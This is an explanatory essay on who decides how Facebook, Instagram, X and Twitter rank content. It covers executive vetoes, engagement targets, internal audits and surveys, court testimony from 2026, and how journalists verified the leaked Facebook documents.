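Facebook's Public Policy team, whose members deal with elected officials, also commented on ranking changes. According to a December 2020 document that Bloomberg News describes, people on this team would "commonly veto" a launch if it did significant harm to "politically sensitive actors." The document's author proposed a firewall between staff with political roles and those designing the platform, like the separation between a newspaper's business and editorial departments. Osborne answered that the team responsible for the content rules takes advice from many departments, including engineering, human rights, civil rights and safety.

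Roose and colleagues report two examples from people who knew of the discussions. A proposed feature, "Correct the record", would have notified users after they interacted with false news. Policy executives vetoed it, these people said, because it would mostly have notified people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Another tool demoted "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook limited it to groups after the policy team found that extending it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

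Rosen denied that political concerns or lower usage had stopped either project. He said "correct the record" had not worked as well as hoped. He argued that applying the hate-bait demotion to pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that opponents could reduce a page's reach by filling it with abuse. The second risk is serious and would be a good reason to limit the tool even if its effects were politically balanced.

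Other documents suggest that political fear played some part. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe two internal posts by employees. The first, from August 2019, said Facebook had dropped an update meant to favour high-quality news because it wanted to avoid accusations of "perceived anti-conservative bias." The second, written a year later by another employee, said the public relations department and News Feed's policy team had rejected a fix for recommendations from highly partisan pages because they expected accusations of bias. Facebook had earlier denied withholding any feed change because of its potential impact on one party. When the reporters asked about the discrepancy, a spokesperson declined to comment.

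In June 2018 the head of the Republican National Committee, the House majority leader and Donald Trump's digital strategist, Brad Parscale, complained about the feed to Facebook executives, including the head of public policy, Joel Kaplan. Parscale later said that "healthy" was a cover word for showing less conservative video.

Policy staff also had to consider that a rule that treats everyone alike will still affect one party more if its supporters share more false stories. Cameron and colleagues cite researchers at MIT and Yale who made this point about Twitter, where Republicans had faced more suspensions but had also posted substantially more misinformation. An uneven effect is a good reason to check a classifier for bias, but if the classifier passes, rejecting it for that effect protects the party whose supporters share more falsehoods.

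### What executives said about time goals

The 2026 trials produced sworn evidence about who sets the goals for rankings. In the Los Angeles case, a woman identified as K.G.M. said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer reminded Zuckerberg of his 2024 statement to Congress that Instagram's teams had no goals to increase the time people spent on the app, then showed him internal documents. The documents appear in *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, in Luciano-Adams's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) and in a report carried by KQ2.

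| Document | Content | Zuckerberg's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| His email, December 2015 | A three-year plan including "Time – +10% for Instagram" | Meta used to give teams such goals and stopped |
| "Milestones" for Instagram, 2022 | Average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026 | An expected result of good work, not a goal |
| Mosseri's performance review, 2022 | Keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens" | Time is one of the few ways to compare Meta with competitors |
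| A message from Mosseri | A "stretch goal" to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent | The same |

Zuckerberg testified that he himself decided to stop giving teams "specific goals around time", Luciano-Adams reports. In the 2025 deposition, which a New Mexico jury watched in March, he said time had been a major goal until sometime in 2017, and that Meta had focused on other measures for most of the decade since.

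Most of the documents about time spent date from 2017 or 2018, which is broadly consistent with that account. The ones from 2022 are harder to reconcile with it. The milestones describe a 15% increase over three years, which would be a goal rather than a forecast if the company responded to a shortfall at Instagram by moving staff, cutting bonuses or refusing launches. Mosseri's review is stronger evidence than the milestones, because a manager who describes his main aim as something "measured by time" has a reason to protect time spent when he decides on launches.

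The jury found Meta and Google liable for harm and awarded K.G.M. $6 million in total (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*), but the verdict doesn't settle what counted as a goal inside Meta.

Two former employees described the goals that August at a trial in Oakland, in a case brought by four states. Béjar said that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users the products had and how long those users stayed, according to Ortutay's *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (2026). He was an employee until 2015 and a contractor from 2019 to 2021, so he is a better witness to the earlier period than to the present.

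George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, said his team wanted "Take a Break", a reminder to stop scrolling, switched on automatically for younger teenagers. He said the proposal wasn't approved because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". By core metrics, he meant how long and how often people used Meta's products.

At one point only 1.8% of teenagers used the reminder, according to an internal document cited in NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri said the reminder had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that Meta made it the default for teenagers in late 2024. A lawyer for the states pointed out that the change came after they had sued. The trial ended in a settlement before the jury could weigh this testimony.

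### X and its owner

At X, actual practice matches formal authority much more closely. In February 2023, soon after Musk bought the company, his post about the Super Bowl drew less engagement than one by President Biden. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and documents, reports that at 2:36 on Monday morning his cousin James Musk asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform".

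Engineers then exempted Musk's posts from filters meant to improve the quality of people's timelines and multiplied the posts' scores by 1,000, according to Daily Maverick's summary of the reporting, *Musk forced algorithm change to help boost his tweets, platformer says* (2023). In the earlier worked example, this multiplier would raise Post A's score from 0.115 to 115, about 650 times Post B's score and a larger increase than any plausible change to the weights on likes or replies could produce.

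Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). That same week, he had asked users to stay tuned during "adjustments to the uh .… 'algorithm'", and people across the site were complaining about how many of his posts they saw. Both facts support the claim that someone changed the ranking in his favour, but they don't confirm the exact figure.

The changes X announced in 2026 look more like ordinary product decisions. In July, Nikita Bier, the head of product, said X would boost posts to people who follow each other. "We noticed this data was missing from the algo," he wrote, adding that replies had come to feel like a battleground with strangers, according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). The change was sensible enough that Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*,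 wondered why it had been necessary. In October, Musk announced the work on predicting viewing time and whether users finish reading.

These announcements name a spokesman but not always the person who made the decision. The public code, for instance, shows the repeated increases in the "not interested" penalty but not the reasons for them. Mick also found in the code a finished but inactive demotion that X calls "negativity". It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. A reader would need X's internal records to learn whether this demotion failed a test, is waiting for one or met with an objection from an executive.

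The advantage of direct control by an owner is that users know whom to blame. But as the 2023 episode shows, staff who object to a special multiplier have nobody to appeal to if the person asking for it also makes the final decision.

### Why engagement usually wins

Money is the obvious explanation for these refusals, since advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion revenue in 2020. Bansal (2026) reports in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* that Kelly Stonelake, who spent nearly 15 years at Meta and is now suing it, called the tension between revenue and reducing the time users spend "very real in product strategy discussions".

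But Facebook didn't always choose whatever earned most at the time. It kept its ranked feed even though it earned more from ads in a test that almost switched ranking off. It adopted MSI in 2018 expecting people to spend less time on the site, which they did. Zuckerberg also testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue.

Long-term revenue explains more. An internal presentation from 2018 reported that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20, which would make young users valuable long before they have much money to spend. But this explanation fits almost any decision. A company thinking decades ahead could refuse a demotion because it reduces visits this month, or approve the same demotion because people will eventually leave a nasty feed.

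Targets and bonuses better explain why short-term losses count for so much. Haugen said that data scientists were discouraged from working on improvements that couldn't show results within three to six months. An integrity team whose proposal makes another team miss its target will meet resistance even if everyone wants a better product in the long run. These incentives matter most in determining which proposals reach a senior executive. They don't explain Zuckerberg's own decisions well, since he isn't working for a team bonus.

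They may not explain Mosseri's decisions either. He testified that he earned about $900,000 a year, plus a bonus of up to half his salary and stock worth over $20 million in some years (Munis, 2026, *Instagram boss reveals he’s paid $900K per year*). In those years the stock was worth more than 40 times the largest possible bonus, so he had far more reason to care about Meta's overall value than about any single target. He denied that either influenced him, said he was "never worried" about the filters affecting the share price, and argued that protecting minors is good for business in the long run.

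Fear of political accusations explains a different set of cases, including the documents about news quality and partisan pages, and perhaps "hate bait". It doesn't explain the trouble with the first "bad for the world" demotion, which was about its effect on sessions. The fear also wasn't overwhelming, because in November 2020, at a time of extreme political tension, Zuckerberg approved a change that predictably reduced Breitbart's reach.

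Executives also say they don't want to decide what is good for people. Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that denying users beauty filters would have been "paternalistic". Bosworth made a more practical argument, that people who are refused something they want will move to apps with fewer restraints. His argument deserves an answer, which data on whether users leave could provide. Without data, the same argument could be used against any restriction.

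Volichenko's example is a good test of how much the worry about paternalism matters. A reminder that is on by default takes no choice away from teenagers, who can dismiss it or turn it off. If the company's main concern had been users' freedom, it could easily have accepted the proposal. On his account, it refused because of the metrics.

That refusal can also be read more charitably. Zuckerberg testified to a "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*. Someone who believes this will see a fall in sessions as evidence that a change has made the product worse, and will refuse it in good faith, believing that the guardrail on engagement protects users as well as revenue.

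Zuckerberg would therefore refuse the same changes whether he was sincere or self-interested, and arguing about which one moved him is unlikely to get far. It is more useful to ask whether the assumption is true. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it can fail because impulse can lengthen a visit while reducing its benefit. In Facebook's own long-running tests, removing quality terms raised activity at first and lowered it later. An executive who relies on the assumption should at least want to see surveys and long-term results before refusing a change because of two weeks of lost sessions.

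Meta later reversed two of its refusals. About 16 months after Zuckerberg resisted a broader change, and after criticism that followed the Capitol riot, the company was expanding its tests of a lower weight for comments and shares on political posts. It also made the break reminder a default, after Volichenko had left and lawsuits had been filed. The timing suggests that a "material" loss of engagement became more acceptable once refusing the change created problems too, though it doesn't prove that outside pressure caused either reversal.

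### How to find out who has the authority

Launches that didn't happen are the place to start when establishing who controls a ranking. Volichenko said that his team failed to get approval, but the published accounts of his testimony don't name the person who withheld it. A company can describe a department's role as advisory even when the department can block launches. Counting how often launches went ahead over the department's objections shows whether it can. If none did, the department has a veto in practice.

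Setting the guardrail may matter more than the decision made at the launch meeting. Whoever decides that sessions must not fall by more than 0.4% has rejected some safety changes before anyone has designed them. At YouTube, the equivalent decision is where to set the minimum levels for its secondary measures, because the software calculates the weights from them. An outsider who wants to know how much YouTube's measures of responsibility count should ask who can change those minimums and whether the same person also answers for growth.

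The owner of a recommender system may not control how it ranks. In TikTok's US joint venture of 2026, for example, a new owner could retrain the prediction models on American users' data and still rank videos with weights chosen by ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok. Control of the US ranking therefore depends on who may change the value model and approve its guardrails, and on whether the other party can refuse an update. None of this can be determined from a list of shareholders or the location of the servers.

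Appeals show how much independence the safety staff have. After the decision on beauty filters, Gould Stewart wrote directly to Zuckerberg that she didn't think it was the right call "given the risks", and mentioned the pressure on her own teenage daughters. But he had already decided, and there was nobody above him to appeal to. The firewall proposed in the December 2020 document would have addressed a different problem by keeping political staff out of the decision.

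Nobody can check any of this later without records, and companies have reasons to keep fewer of them. In the Oakland trial, a lawyer for the states asked about messages between Instagram employees who were preparing a presentation for Mosseri on the harmful content teenagers see. According to the messages, Meta's lawyers had advised them to limit the data he would see because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he hadn't known about this, and that it made sense for staff to want the document to be accurate. He agreed that a product designer would know better than a lawyer which data he needed.

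If the messages are accurate, the lawyers' advice would have left the person responsible for the trade-off knowing less about one side of it. A useful record of the invented harassment test would fit on a page. It would give the 0.4% limit and who set it, the estimate of 1.9 lost visits per harassing view prevented, any objections, who made the final decision, and the reasons that person wrote down before the launch result was known.

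## How company teams look for unintended effects

Launch reviewers can consider only the effects that somebody has measured. In the hypothetical harassment test, none of the five rows of results would have shown whether the new weight also steered some users towards conspiracy groups. Some companies therefore employ people to examine the running system independently of any particular launch. They pose as users, ask real users what went wrong, compare large random groups of users, and occasionally pay outsiders to find faults.

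### Posing as a user

A tester opens a new account with an invented profile, follows a few ordinary pages and records what the system recommends. The tester then accepts some recommendations, records the next batch, and repeats this for days or weeks. Because the account starts with no history, its recommendations mostly reflect the profile, the first few choices and the system's response to them.

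Facebook's best-known test of this kind dates from July 2019, according to CBS News, and used a fictional 41-year-old mother from North Carolina named "Carol". The study's accounts followed a few verified or high-quality conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that the page recommendations turned polarizing within a day. The accounts then got recommendations for QAnon, the false theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. This took two days according to NBC News, while Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook staffers fault own products* says it took up to a week. A similar account in India, for a fictional 21-year-old woman, soon received graphic violence and doctored pictures of airstrikes on Pakistan.

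The test shows that a short path to QAnon existed, but not how many people took it. The memo on Carol says she found most of what she followed through recommendations, so the account accepted them more readily than a typical user would. A real user would also have friends whose posts competed for space. Company logs can supply the number of real users who took such a path. A 2016 internal presentation, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020, said that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools.

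The tester's own behaviour can also distort the result. When Béjar described his tests of Instagram to a New Mexico jury in February 2026, Meta's lawyers asked why he had been "lingering" on "disgusting" videos (Hughes 2026, *Meta assails former executive at New Mexico trial*). The question was fair because a feed that counts viewing time treats a pause as interest. A tester can control for this by fixing the viewing time in advance and running a second account that differs in only one respect.

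Facebook told NBC News that Carol was one hypothetical user, and that the study had helped inform its decision to remove QAnon. It made that decision in October 2020, 15 months after the test. In a passage that Hack Liberty reproduces, NBC News reported that such experiments had led Facebook to adjust recommendations and feed rankings, but that for a long time the company did not act against the groups themselves. An integrity researcher who resigned in August 2020 wrote that "key decision makers" had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising interventions.

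### Asking people what went wrong

Moderators can count the posts that break the rules, but users may feel harassed by posts that don't. Instagram tried to count these experiences in 2021 with a survey called BEEF, for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Béjar, then a consultant to the well-being team, helped to create it. The procedure appears in a slide deck by Instagram (2024), which staff wrote in 2021 and lawyers later filed in court:

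1. Researchers collected complaints from all the channels through which users reach the company, and sorted them into a framework from which they took the top 22 issues.
2. They asked a random sample of users about five of the 22, chosen at random for each person.
3. Each question had three possible answers: yes, in the last 7 days; yes, but longer ago; and no. The middle answer gives people somewhere to put an older incident, so that they don't report it as a recent one.
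4. Anyone with a recent bad experience answered further questions about one of them, including where it happened, how often, and what they did about it.
5. The survey also went to a holdout group, which had not received the changes that the well-being teams made in the first half of 2021.

One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Another asked whether other people's posts had made the respondent feel worse about themselves. Accounts of the sample size range from nearly 238,000, in Particle's *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*, to 270,000, in Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*. Either figure implies an average of more than 50,000 answers per question, so chance error in the overall rates is small.

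In the previous week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the issues they were asked about. This figure isn't a rate of harm, because the 22 issues include seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and too few people seeing one's posts. It also understates the share who had experienced any of the 22, because nobody was asked about all of them. The rates for individual issues are more useful. According to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 25.3% had witnessed hate.

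Some widely quoted figures for younger teenagers are too high. On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Zuckerberg a set of percentages that, as he later explained, covered only teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience. Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, warns readers about the error. Since 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds had reported one, multiplying by 0.541 gives approximate rates for the whole age group:

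| Reported by 13- to 15-year-olds for the past week | In the email | Approximate rate for all |
|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Were bullied | 21.8% | 11.8% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21.3% |

The first result agrees with the 13% that Tansa reports, which is still about one child in eight in a single week. Instagram also found differences between girls and boys that the averages didn't show. In this age group, 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves, compared with 14.6% of boys, while boys were more likely to have been bullied.

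Meta spokesman Stone objected that the survey covered users worldwide and didn't precisely define an unwanted advance, according to an article carried by afridaynews (2023). These objections make the absolute level of unwanted advances uncertain, but they matter less for comparisons between groups that answered the same question. A bigger problem for the age figures is that a third of respondents left before the age question, which came last.

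The answers about where an experience happened may be the most useful to someone setting weights. Of the people who had received unwanted advances, 68.6% said it had happened in private messages. Changing the feed's weights could affect which strangers find an account, but it wouldn't stop them from sending messages. Feeling worse because of other people's posts is much closer to a ranking problem, and other Instagram teams had already proposed a cap on how much content people saw from beauty and fashion influencers.

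Instagram's holdout comparison detected only three differences. People with the latest changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about privacy. The researchers had designed the sample to detect a difference of one percentage point, so they could have missed smaller improvements.

Béjar's email also said that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases. That is two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience. Many of the people who didn't report had nothing to report, such as those who had merely seen too many ads, but a ranking model that learns about harm only from reports will still miss a lot of it.

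Béjar gave evidence about this work in three trials in 2026. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that in Oakland he called safety "not a meaningful priority" at Meta and disputed Zuckerberg's 2021 statement that it was "just not true" that the company put profit first. Meta denied the allegations. *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyers in Los Angeles said he had averaged only three hours a week as a consultant and knew little about the company's safety work after 2015. These points weaken his evidence about executives' priorities more than his evidence about the survey, which the documents support. The same article says the survey found that 60% of users had been bullied within a week, which is very different from the survey's own results.

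### Comparing random groups

An A/B test normally examines one change, but a team can also use a long-running holdout to audit the whole ranking system. Twitter's researchers did this with the 1% of users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared them with a random group of users who had the ranked feed. They studied posts by 3,634 elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020, and measured how much further the posts travelled with ranking:

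**amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached − 1) × 100%**

If a party's posts reached 10% of the chronological group and 20% of the ranked group, the amplification would be 100%. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Canada, it was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries, with Germany the exception. Ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources in the United States. The researchers found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderates.

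The study couldn't show why ranking helped the right more, and Twitter said so when it published the findings in October 2021. Conservative politicians' followers may reply and repost more, the politicians may write in a style that scores well under the weights, or the prediction models may make errors that favour them. The experiment compared ranking with no ranking, so it couldn't separate these possible causes. Twitter could have tested versions of the ranked feed that differed in one part, such as a smaller reply weight, to see whether the gap narrowed.

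Ranking still influenced what the chronological group saw, because its members saw reposts by people whose own feeds were ranked. A chronological feed also favours accounts that post often, so it isn't politically neutral. The study is therefore strong evidence of unequal amplification relative to the chronological feed, but weak evidence about whether anyone should change a weight to remove it.

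### Paying outsiders to find faults

Companies have long paid outsiders "bounties" for finding security flaws. In the summer of 2021, Twitter ran a week-long bounty contest for finding bias in the software that cropped photos for its timeline. The software predicted where people would look first and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. A tiny difference in score could therefore decide which of two people appeared in the preview, much as it decides which post comes first in a ranking.

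In 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's automatic image crops favoured white faces. Twitter's own researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), found in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that the software differed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and by 8% in favour of women over men. Twitter then held a contest to find harms in the software, and gave entrants the code and a guide for scoring harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, gradually altered artificial faces and found that the software scored them higher when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found a bias against people with white or grey hair, and a preference for Latin over Arabic script.

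Contestants competing for a first prize of $3,500 found biases that the company had not looked for in its tests of race and sex. But Twitter had chosen software that was easy to open to outsiders. It had already stopped cropping most photos on phones that May, and anyone could run the software on a home computer with their own pictures. The timeline's ranking depends on users' private histories, which Twitter couldn't give to contestants. Kulynych himself argued that many harms result from designing a product to maximise engagement, rather than from accidental bugs. Contestants looking for bugs would be unlikely to question that goal.

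### From a finding to a new weight

These findings can change a weight only after the people reviewing launches accept some measure of the problem. Surveys are hard to use as that measure because they need so many answers. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 19% in the share of teenagers who feel worse about themselves, a team needs about 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² = 25,600 answers in each group, by the usual formula. If each person answers five of 22 questions, the team needs about 113,000 respondents per group, or 225,000 in all, which is close to the size of Instagram's survey.

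A single weight would probably have a smaller effect. Detecting a fall of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many answers, 2.56 million per group, which is more than all the accounts in either group of the invented harassment test. The app, by contrast, records every session automatically. A launch review that requires statistical significance will therefore detect small losses of engagement much more often than small gains in how people feel, even if the reviewers care equally about both. One remedy is to use the large survey to validate a measure that is easier to collect, such as views of posts that a classifier links to feeling worse, and then use that measure in routine tests.

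To build such a classifier, the team needs data that link survey answers to particular posts. Meta's older survey of rule-breaking and other "integrity problems", TRIPS, couldn't yet provide such data in early 2021. Its internal page listed linking answers to specific content as a goal for the next two years, along with giving product teams a way to test changes against the survey.

A finding also has to reach someone who can change the ranking and whose own targets include the problem. In November 2020 Béjar and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing bad experiences as users defined them. The company gave them more resources and the survey, but did not adopt all their recommendations on regular measurement, reporting and goals. Without such goals, a product team has to explain a fall in sessions but not a bad survey result.

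In his earlier job as a Facebook engineering director, Béjar had been responsible for addressing the problem. He worked with Yale psychologists on the forms that 13- and 14-year-olds used to report posts. In one early test, 43% of those who completed a report in the more serious cases contacted a trusted adult, up from 19% with the old form. He told the Los Angeles jury that in those years he could raise a concern and "just be able to run with it."

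Finally, a team needs somewhere to take a finding that the owner rejects. Béjar used the normal route in 2021. He raised his concerns with three senior executives, had colleagues check his email and then sent it to Zuckerberg. He later met Mosseri, but says the leadership ignored the problem. His email asked for research and for tools to teach people better behaviour but did not propose a specific weight, which may have made it easier to put aside. An escalation route works better if the recipient must answer in writing by a set date.

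### Inside the product group or apart from it

A team inside the product group has easier access to data and engineers, and hears about changes before they launch. But it shares a boss and targets with the people whose work it examines, and that boss can reassign its staff. Mosseri testified that Instagram transferred nine employees to its well-being team in 2019. Béjar called the team "tragically understaffed" and said that managers often moved its members to more urgent projects.

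A separate team can report bad news without asking the product's managers, but has to persuade them to act on it. Facebook's civic integrity team had trouble persuading managers even though it came out of the product group that built election-day reminders. Zuckerberg agreed to create the team but initially gave it no additional staff, a former employee told Bloomberg News. As the team grew, it had to explain how each proposal would affect growth and engagement. In February 2026, a former safety executive, apparently Béjar, testified that colleagues outside safety had "whittled down" proposals during onerous approvals (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Gave Short Shrift To Safety Efforts, Ex-Exec Testifies*).

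It is probably best for different people to measure unintended effects and fix them. People outside the product group would run the surveys and audits, so that nobody with an engagement target could choose the questions. Engineers inside the group would design the fixes, since they know what the ranking code can do. The measurement team would still be exposed to budget cuts, because no product stops working without it.

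### What happened to the teams

| Team | What happened | Reason or reply |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's civic integrity team | Merged into a central integrity group in December 2020 | Guy Rosen said the company had not disbanded it, but had integrated it so that its election work could apply more widely |
| Meta's responsible innovation team | Disbanded in 2022 | Meta said that most of its roughly two dozen members would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
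| Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Lost nearly all its staff in November 2022 | Musk said Twitter was losing over $4 million a day and had no choice but to cut jobs |
| Facebook researchers studying bad experiences | About half lost their jobs in 2023, as Béjar understands it | Part of the company-wide cuts of Meta's "year of efficiency" |

Facebook kept the civic integrity team's expertise after the merger, and a central group could have given it more reach. But Frances Haugen, a former member of the team, told Congress that the merger felt like a "betrayal" of Facebook's promises to people who had given up a lot to protect the 2020 election, Bloomberg News reports. False claims about the result were still spreading at the time. Twitter lost more through its layoffs. Its ethics team had run the cropping contest and helped present the amplification study, and had little more than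 a year before the layoffs to look for the cause of the political gap.

Judging by its public statements about the August 2026 code release, X now leaves more of this work to outsiders. But the code contains no random comparison groups or records of what people saw, so nobody can use it to repeat the amplification study. Meta still surveys people about its rankings, as in its Reels test, but in the question it published, it asks whether a video matched their interests, not whether it upset them.

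Under the settlement that ended the Oakland trial in August 2026, an outside auditor would have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents to check the promised protections for teenagers. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding. But Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked on these problems, said the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Béjar objected that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm", according to Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *You only get like two hours of alcohol*.

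### Did leaks and lawsuits restrict the research?

Internal research can become evidence against the company that paid for it. According to Fortune (2026), New Mexico's lawyers told a jury that Meta had found problematic use among one in three teenagers and hadn't disclosed it. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage such research, since a company that never does it has no such finding to disclose.

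The most direct allegation that company lawyers restricted internal research concerns virtual reality at Meta. In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress, and provided documents, that after Haugen's leak in 2021 lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in the company's headsets. Meta said the employees had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022. Both accounts could be true, because a count of approved studies doesn't show which questions, if any, the lawyers removed. The messages about Mosseri's "litigation exposure" suggest that legal concerns also limited research at Instagram, if they are accurate.

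Some of the alleged restrictions came before Haugen's leak. Béjar testified that when he returned in 2019, a researcher told him that staff could no longer talk about addiction and that the company had renamed it "problematic use". In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 allege that Meta then stopped the project and buried the results. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers, which would be a reason to design a better study as well as to distrust this one.

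Meta continued some research on sensitive subjects after 2021. In the 2023–24 school year it worked with the University of Chicago on Project MYST, a study of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. One in three of the teenagers reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms, and parental involvement had little effect on problematic use, according to testimony reported in the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico's case against parent company of Facebook, Instagram enters third week*. Meta didn't publish the study, and New Mexico's lawyers had to obtain it for the trial.

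Meta kept studying harm after the leaks, but staff describe more legal control over what they could ask, write down and show to executives. It is hard to tell how much of that control came from leaks and lawsuits, since the company already had reasons to avoid unwelcome findings. During the New Mexico trial, a spokesman repeated Meta's general response that any suggestion that it puts growth ahead of safety is "simply not true", according to the Albuquerque Journal. To test the staff's account, an auditor would need the proposals researchers submitted, the studies they finished, and a record of what each reviewer changed or refused.

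## Reporting from documents and insiders

A reporter who wants to write that Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020 needs evidence of the date, the weight, the decision and whether the change reached users. One document rarely supports all four. A proposal may include the weight but not the decision, and an employee's complaint may describe an effect without including either. The reporter has to obtain the material, confirm that it is genuine and date it. The reporter then has to separate opinions from decisions, find out who approved the change and whether it launched, and ask the company to respond to the account.

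### How the Facebook documents came out

Frances Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network before she left in 2021. Staff posted research there for colleagues to comment on, so she could collect material from teams she had never worked with. She gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, and her lawyers also sent them to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what American companies tell investors.

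The Journal began its series in September 2021. It could name people such as Anna Stepanov, who wrote the memo about Zuckerberg's response to her proposal. It also looked for evidence outside the company. One internal document quoted a 2018 email from Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, who complained that the new ranking rewarded his most divisive posts. His example was a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race.

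Peretti stood to gain from complaining, so Hagey and Horwitz also interviewed more than a dozen publishing executives and cited traffic figures from the data firm Comscore. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% and Breitbart's fell 46%. These figures support the claim that publishers lost readers after the change, but not Peretti's claim that divisive posts did best.

In October, 17 American news organisations obtained the copies that Haugen's lawyers had given to Congress. With more reporters reading the documents, more subjects were reported. Merrill and Oremus, at the Washington Post, pieced together the debate over the emoji weights, which the Journal had not covered. But these copies had employees' names blacked out, so readers can't tell whether the person who answered a warning about those weights with "It's possible" was a new engineer or the head of the team.

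Gizmodo then published documents in batches, after independent experts helped review and redact them. Security experts had warned that some of the documents were detailed enough to help people evade Facebook's defences. The batch on ranking appeared in May 2022, nearly seven months after the Post's article, and let readers check some of the reporting against its sources.

Facebook disputed the interpretation of the documents but did not dispute their authenticity. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, accused the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations", and Zuckerberg told investors that news organisations were using leaks selectively to "paint a false picture of our company". The company also published two sets of Instagram research slides, with notes disputing some of their wording, which helped reporters by confirming that the slides were real.

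### What a document can establish

Without that confirmation, a reporter can check whether separate documents refer to each other and can question the people named in them. An outside correspondent like Peretti is especially useful because he can compare the leaked text with his own copy.

Dating a document means finding out when someone wrote it and which period it describes. The angry reaction was worth five likes in 2017, but its weight had been zero for 13 months when Merrill and Oremus published their article. They asked Facebook for the current value, and a spokesperson confirmed it was still zero. If they hadn't asked, readers could easily have mistaken the old weight for the current one.

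The hardest step is often telling an opinion from a decision, because on an internal forum the two look alike.

| Document | Example from Facebook | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Comment under a post | "It's possible", in reply to the warning about emoji | One employee accepted that there was a risk |
| Proposal | A late-2019 plan to make "love" and "sad" worth four likes | Staff considered the change |
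| Account of a meeting | Stepanov's April 2020 memo | One participant's version of a decision |
| List of launches | An April 2021 list of updates to recommendations in the feed | The changes went through |

Launch lists are particularly valuable. According to Cameron and colleagues, the April 2021 list included tweaks meant to increase sessions and screen time among teenagers and young adults. Zuckerberg has testified that time spent stopped being a major goal in 2017. The list is good evidence of what one part of Facebook was building four years later, but it doesn't refute him, since a team can pursue screen time without a company-wide goal.

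In April 2019 Facebook created a way to demote posts that attracted a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus reported that it was unclear from the documents where the company used it or what effect it had. In such cases, a reporter can ask former members of the team, look for later documents that mention results, or test the feed from outside. If none of these settles the question, the reporter should state in the story what remains unknown, as Merrill and Oremus did.

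### TikTok's formula and Kentucky's black boxes

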